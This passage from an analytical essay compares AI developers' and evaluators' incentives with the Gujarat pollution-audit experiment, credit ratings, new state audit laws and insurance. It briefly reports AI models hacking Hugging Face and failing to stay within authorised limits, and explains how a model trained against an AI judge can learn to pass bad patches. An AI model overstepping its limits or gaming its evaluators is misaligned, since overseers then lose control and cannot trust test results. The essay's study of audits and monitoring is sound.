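Economists and machine-learning experts made similar forecasts, which is evidence against the idea that people who work on AI are unusually optimistic about it. However, at least one economist forecast a slowdown, and no machine-learning expert did. Becker and colleagues also combined academics and staff of leading AI companies into one group when reporting results, so readers can't tell from the published averages whether the companies' staff were more optimistic. They paid the experts for accuracy, but the payment could not fall below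 zero. They acknowledge that this made the scoring rule improper, because beyond a certain point a larger error did not reduce the payment further.

### When optimists refuse to take part

These results are from early 2025 and do not cover later tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

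This time, selection worked in the opposite direction. Programmers who expected the most from AI often refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably put off more people. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI. Studying only the remaining volunteers would underestimate both how much programmers believe in AI and how much it helps them.

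In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial time saving. Their forecasts therefore still seem to be somewhat informative about where AI helps. The comparison doesn't show whether the programmers had become less overconfident about its average benefit.

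METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might make an attractive chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may add little to the project.

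Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates. They might also have corrected too far, or have done work for which AI was less useful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey can't show what the typical technical worker believes.

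The same problem affects AI companies' surveys of their own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier trials had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work, though managers may have their own reasons to report success.

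### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. The scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On more than 90% of the work, it at least "collaborated", meaning it did large pieces under close direction. No measured area was fully autonomous.

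Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. If they wrongly promoted one in ten tasks from "collaborates" to "leads", a reported 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%, which would still be a steep rise since February. Human raters could check for this bias by grading a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds the work up. The same is true of Anthropic's claim, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of work they had forecast, but took longer to finish.

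Outsiders have had few ways to check such claims. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic gave METR much more access between August and October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI.

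Insiders do not seem to have exaggerated on this question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an outside forecaster, had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

METR's conclusion is only a partly independent check of Anthropic's beliefs, because it relied in part on Anthropic's own version of a capability index and on staff reports that METR found hard to interpret. Chan and Huamani add that progress may have been slower on messy tasks that are difficult to grade. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown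 Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to trust the two organisations.

### Other reasons to press ahead

Commercial pressure can lead a company to take a risk even when it judges that risk correctly. Suppose a developer believes that releasing a model would do 1 unit of harm, but sees a 90% chance that a rival will release a similar one if it holds back. Holding back would then prevent only 0.1 units of harm on average, and the developer might lose its lead. It may proceed while wishing that everyone would stop. This fits Anthropic's June 2026 call, which The Next Web also described, for a verifiable way to slow or pause development worldwide.

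Companies may also state more confidence than they have. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its research is accelerating. The same claim can support a warning to governments, so its effect on Anthropic's interests is not straightforward. Paying executives for accurate private forecasts could reveal any overstatement to investors.

Critics sometimes call developers overconfident when they only disagree with the developers' estimates. If a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 5% and a critic puts it at 50%, at least one of them is wrong, but calibration is measured over many forecasts, and neither has a long record of forecasting AI disasters. They might also agree on 5% and disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. The decision to build a model is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's beliefs than a recorded probability would be.

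### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies sometimes paused work when things went wrong, which we would not expect if they selected only for people who dismiss danger. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The heads of both companies then called for slower development.

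These decisions were costly, so they are better evidence of concern than statements alone. They count against the simplest selection account, in which only people who can't be persuaded of the risks remain in charge. They are still compatible with selection for overconfident developers who learn from experience, since most of the pauses followed incidents or failed tests, and such developers would also stop after a bad surprise. Fear of lawsuits or regulation could also lead developers to pause.

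The calls for restraint are harder to interpret. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but most of the year it examined came before the chief executive's appeal of 12 September, so the finding does not show that the company ignored him. A pause does not show whether a developer had misjudged the risk either, because a company that correctly puts the chance of a serious incident at 10% for each training run will still have one in about every ten runs. To find out whether its staff are overconfident, the company would have to record their forecasts before each run, along with those of outsiders given the same information, and include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

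## Evidence on evaluators and auditors: who chooses, pays and scores them

Outside evaluators can check a developer's view of its own models, but the developer often chooses the evaluator. Suppose the evidence on a new model implies a 20% chance of a serious failure within a year. One evaluator, Anna, reports 20%. Ben also believes 20%, but he is lenient and reports 5% because he wants the developer to hire him again. Carla is overconfident, so she reports 5% and believes it. A developer that wants a low figure will be happy with either Ben or Carla, much as buyers in the laboratory preferred the adviser who sounded surest.

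Leniency and overconfidence need different remedies. If Ben's pay depends on accuracy, he may report what he thinks. Carla already reports what she thinks, so the same pay would not change her figure. She may even be keener than Anna to accept it, because she expects to score well. Comparing enough of her past estimates with their outcomes could reveal her mistake. If the developer did not choose the evaluator, it could not seek out either Ben or Carla.

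### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

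Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
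- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems across all pollutants, using the study's regression estimates.

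| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore eliminated about four-fifths of false reports of compliance. The researchers favoured old-system plants whose auditors also worked under the reform, so the old-system plants in this comparison were not a random sample. But a comparison of all the reports that auditors filed over the two years gave a similar result.

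The auditors under the old system were probably lenient rather than mistaken. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range, and 59% above the limit. Honest errors would not cluster just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. An auditor who sincerely underestimated pollution would have done so at both groups of plants. Auditors who skipped the measurements may not have known the true pollution level, but they knew they were reporting readings they had not taken.

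Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus helped, although its timing was not random and something else could have changed at the same time.

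About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions but remained above the limit. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. More accurate reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

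### Credit ratings and shopping for opinions

An evaluator of an AI model often has to predict what might go wrong. Credit ratings are a closer comparison than pollution readings, which describe the present, because they estimate whether a borrower will repay. Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

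This pattern fits leniency better than overconfidence, since there is no obvious reason for an agency's honest mistakes to grow with the value of the client. But people can come to believe what is profitable for them to believe, so the study doesn't rule out sincere bias. Griffin and Tang (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Later downgrades were more likely where the two teams' accuracy differed more.

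A borrower can also get a flattering rating from agencies that are neither lenient nor overconfident, by asking several and publishing only the best rating. Suppose each agency's rating is right on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is one grade. The best of two ratings will then be 0.56 grades too high on average, the best of three 0.85, and the best of five 1.16. Paying the agencies for accuracy would do little about this, because each is already doing its best. Requiring the borrower to publish every rating it asked for would solve the problem, since readers could then take the average.

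### How developers arrange outside evaluation

The companies that build the most capable AI models have more control over their evaluators than these borrowers did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. When a developer shares more, it usually negotiates an individual contract whose terms outsiders rarely see. It can also influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's research pace, Anthropic cut evidence from the public version of the review.

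Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of whole companies, including how they use models internally and make safety decisions. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general, and level 2 soon for those closest to the state of the art.

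An assurance level describes the evidence behind a conclusion, not the probability that the conclusion is right. Readers may still treat it as a measure of confidence, in which case it matters whether level 2 conclusions prove wrong less often than level 1 conclusions. Checking this would require counting how often later incidents or audits overturn conclusions at each level. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public studies of the quality of audits and auditors, which could include such a count. They also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and expire when these no longer hold, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

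To keep auditors independent, the proposal would standardise the terms on which companies hire them, impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry, and make auditors disclose their financial relationships. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This body could repeat a sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgently exploring alternatives to having the company under audit pay the auditor, but their main recommendations do not include a replacement. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they know the work well but could also gain from more demand for it.

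Deeper access may make sincere bias worse. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are closely involved with a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, changing the auditors' incentives was enough to change most of their reports, so sincere bias was not the main problem there. But pollution auditors read a number off an instrument. An evaluator who spends months inside an AI company judging whether its safeguards are good enough has far more room to adopt the company's view without noticing. Rotating evaluators could help, as could asking a second team to judge the same evidence without meeting the staff.

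### What the new state laws require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits from 2028 for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

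The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it can't keep an unfavourable report entirely secret.

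The rule on fees doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient, because an auditor also wants next year's work. If a critical report raises the chance of losing a client by 40 percentage points, and that client would bring in $1 million of future profit, the report costs the auditor $400,000 on average, even though no payment depends on the result. Gujarat's old rules made plants change auditors every three years, which Illinois's audit provisions don't require, but most plants in Gujarat still got the reports they wanted.

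Even an honest auditor in Illinois may not correct a developer's overconfidence. The audit covers compliance with the act, which mainly means publishing a safety framework, following it and disclosing risk assessments. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still badly underestimate the risks. The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that the audit rule covers.

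California has chosen a voluntary scheme. Its Senate Bill 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, has confirmed that the governor signed it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* wrongly states that the bill failed. It describes an earlier version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private verifier's standards. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no such protection. A court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive.

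The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. CIO Dive reports that a second law, Assembly Bill 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence.

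Connecticut is testing private verification before deciding whether to rely on it. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists Public Act 26-100, a new law that requires the state's consumer protection department to run a pilot in which third parties check compliance with state law. AI Frontiers reports that the department may approve up to five verifiers, and that their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) calls for a working group to review the laws under which such organisations operate and to report by February 2027.

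The table compares the rules in Illinois and California with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois | California (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Researchers, by lot | Developer | Whoever wants an audit; none is compulsory |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Developer | The company under assessment may pay |
| Can the fee depend on a favourable result? | In practice, yes | No | No | No |
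| Does anyone repeat part of the audit? | Rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required | Not required |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | Not required | Not required |

Both American laws forbid the most blatant way of buying a good report, but neither adopts the random assignment, central payment or repeat inspections that accompanied honest reporting in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment gives a reason to check AI auditors' work early, though it doesn't show that audits under these laws will fail. AI auditors may care more about their public reputation than the auditors in Gujarat did, and their reports will be easier to read.

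### Insurers instead of verifiers

AI Frontiers argues that verifiers whom developers choose and pay have a financial reason to lower their standards. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. An insurer that charged for a 5% risk while believing it was 20% would expect to lose money.

The essay also sets out some of the case for private verification. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball, who have developed versions of the idea, want governments to license private bodies because legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies do, and because fixed rules soon go out of date. On this view, verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their standards. But competition for clients could also push standards down, as it apparently did in Gujarat.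 Supporters could reply that private auditors in the same experiment became much more honest once someone else chose and paid them, so a state could keep private verifiers and change only how they get their work. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers, but according to AI Frontiers, developers would typically still choose and pay them.

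Insurance is a better remedy for leniency than for overconfidence. Suppose covering a developer will cost an insurer an average of $10 million a year, and five insurers honestly estimate the cost at $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million. If each charges its estimate, the developer will buy from the one that most underestimates the risk. Unlike a verifier, that insurer loses money by its mistake, so it has a strong reason to learn from it. But it may learn slowly, because if a claim has a 1% chance of arising each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one.

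Very large losses create a further problem, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year and would cost $10 billion, but the insurer would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion. The average harm is $100 million a year, of which the insurer bears only $10 million. It keeps the premium in good years and escapes most of the loss in a terrible one, so it is in a similar position to an executive with stock options. Requiring insurers to hold more capital would reduce this advantage, and so would state cover for the largest losses if the state charged a fair price.

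An insurer could also hire the auditor, who would then work for a client that loses money when audits are too lenient. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as one of the groups that need reliable audits. They want governments that buy services from frontier developers to require explicit insurance cover for AI-related risks.

### AI models as judges

An AI model that judges another model's work can be overconfident, even though it earns no fee and has no client to keep. A developer can also choose it because it gives generous scores.

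In a 2026 study by Kaddour and colleagues, the models that reviewed finished patches were far too confident. The judge that Damani and colleagues trained in 2025 was poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets. Using several AI judges may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes, as Kaddour and colleagues' models often did.

Repeat inspection works for machines as well as for auditors. Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of good patches and 40% of bad ones, and 30% of all patches are good. It passes 55% of them, and only about half of those are good. If people re-examine a random sample, they can estimate how often the judge passes good and bad patches. They can then recover the true success rate from its verdicts:

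(55% − 40%) / (90% − 40%) = 30%.

The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the developer trains the model against this judge, and the model learns to write bad patches that look convincing. The judge now passes 60% of bad patches instead of 40%, so its overall pass rate rises to 69%. The old correction then estimates a success rate of 58%, but the true rate is still 30%. OpenAI saw a similar divergence in its experiment with a weak grader. Testers therefore need to repeat the human checks after each round of training, on examples that the developer can't predict.

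### Rewarding evaluators for accurate confidence

The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for accurate readings, not for knowing how accurate their readings were. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues took the auditor's reading minus the engineers' reading, in standard deviations. They averaged these differences for water and for air, and then took

Δ(all) = [Δ(water) + Δ(air)] / 2.

An auditor whose readings all matched the engineers' scored zero, and so did an auditor who reported one water pollutant a standard deviation too low and another a standard deviation too high. The formula is good at detecting a steady bias in the plant's favour, which was the problem in Gujarat. But auditors had no way to report doubt about a reading, and the bonuses could not show whether they knew which of their readings to trust.

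Paying for stated probabilities would fill that gap, but it would not make Ben honest by itself. Suppose he earns $100,000 × (1 − his Brier score). Reporting 5% instead of the 20% he believes would lower his expected pay from $84,000 to $81,750. He will still report 5% if the lower figure makes the developer more likely to hire him again and that is worth more than $2,250 to him. Duflo and colleagues similarly expect repeat inspections to have little effect while a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Payment for accuracy therefore works best when the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

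Carla's overconfidence would show only in a long record. If she reports a 5% risk for each of ten models whose true risk is 20%, there is a 62% chance that at least two will fail. If the true risk were 5%, that chance would be 9%. Two failures would therefore be a strong warning, but at one audit a year, ten results would take ten years to collect. The catastrophes in the Illinois law, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, should be far too rare to score. Evaluators could build a record sooner by giving probabilities for more common events, such as whether outsiders will break a given safeguard within six months or whether a second team will get the same test result.

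Entrants in forecasting tournaments and the small models in the training experiments are already rewarded this way. The critic that Wu and colleagues used is in effect an AI evaluator that learns to predict rewards accurately.

The new laws don't require the same of auditors. An Illinois audit report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any significant breaches of the act, but it doesn't have to give the probability that a conclusion is right. In California, designated verifiers must report each year on their standards, methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to report how often their earlier conclusions proved correct. The agency that will designate them hasn't had to publish its criteria yet, so it could still ask applicants for that record.
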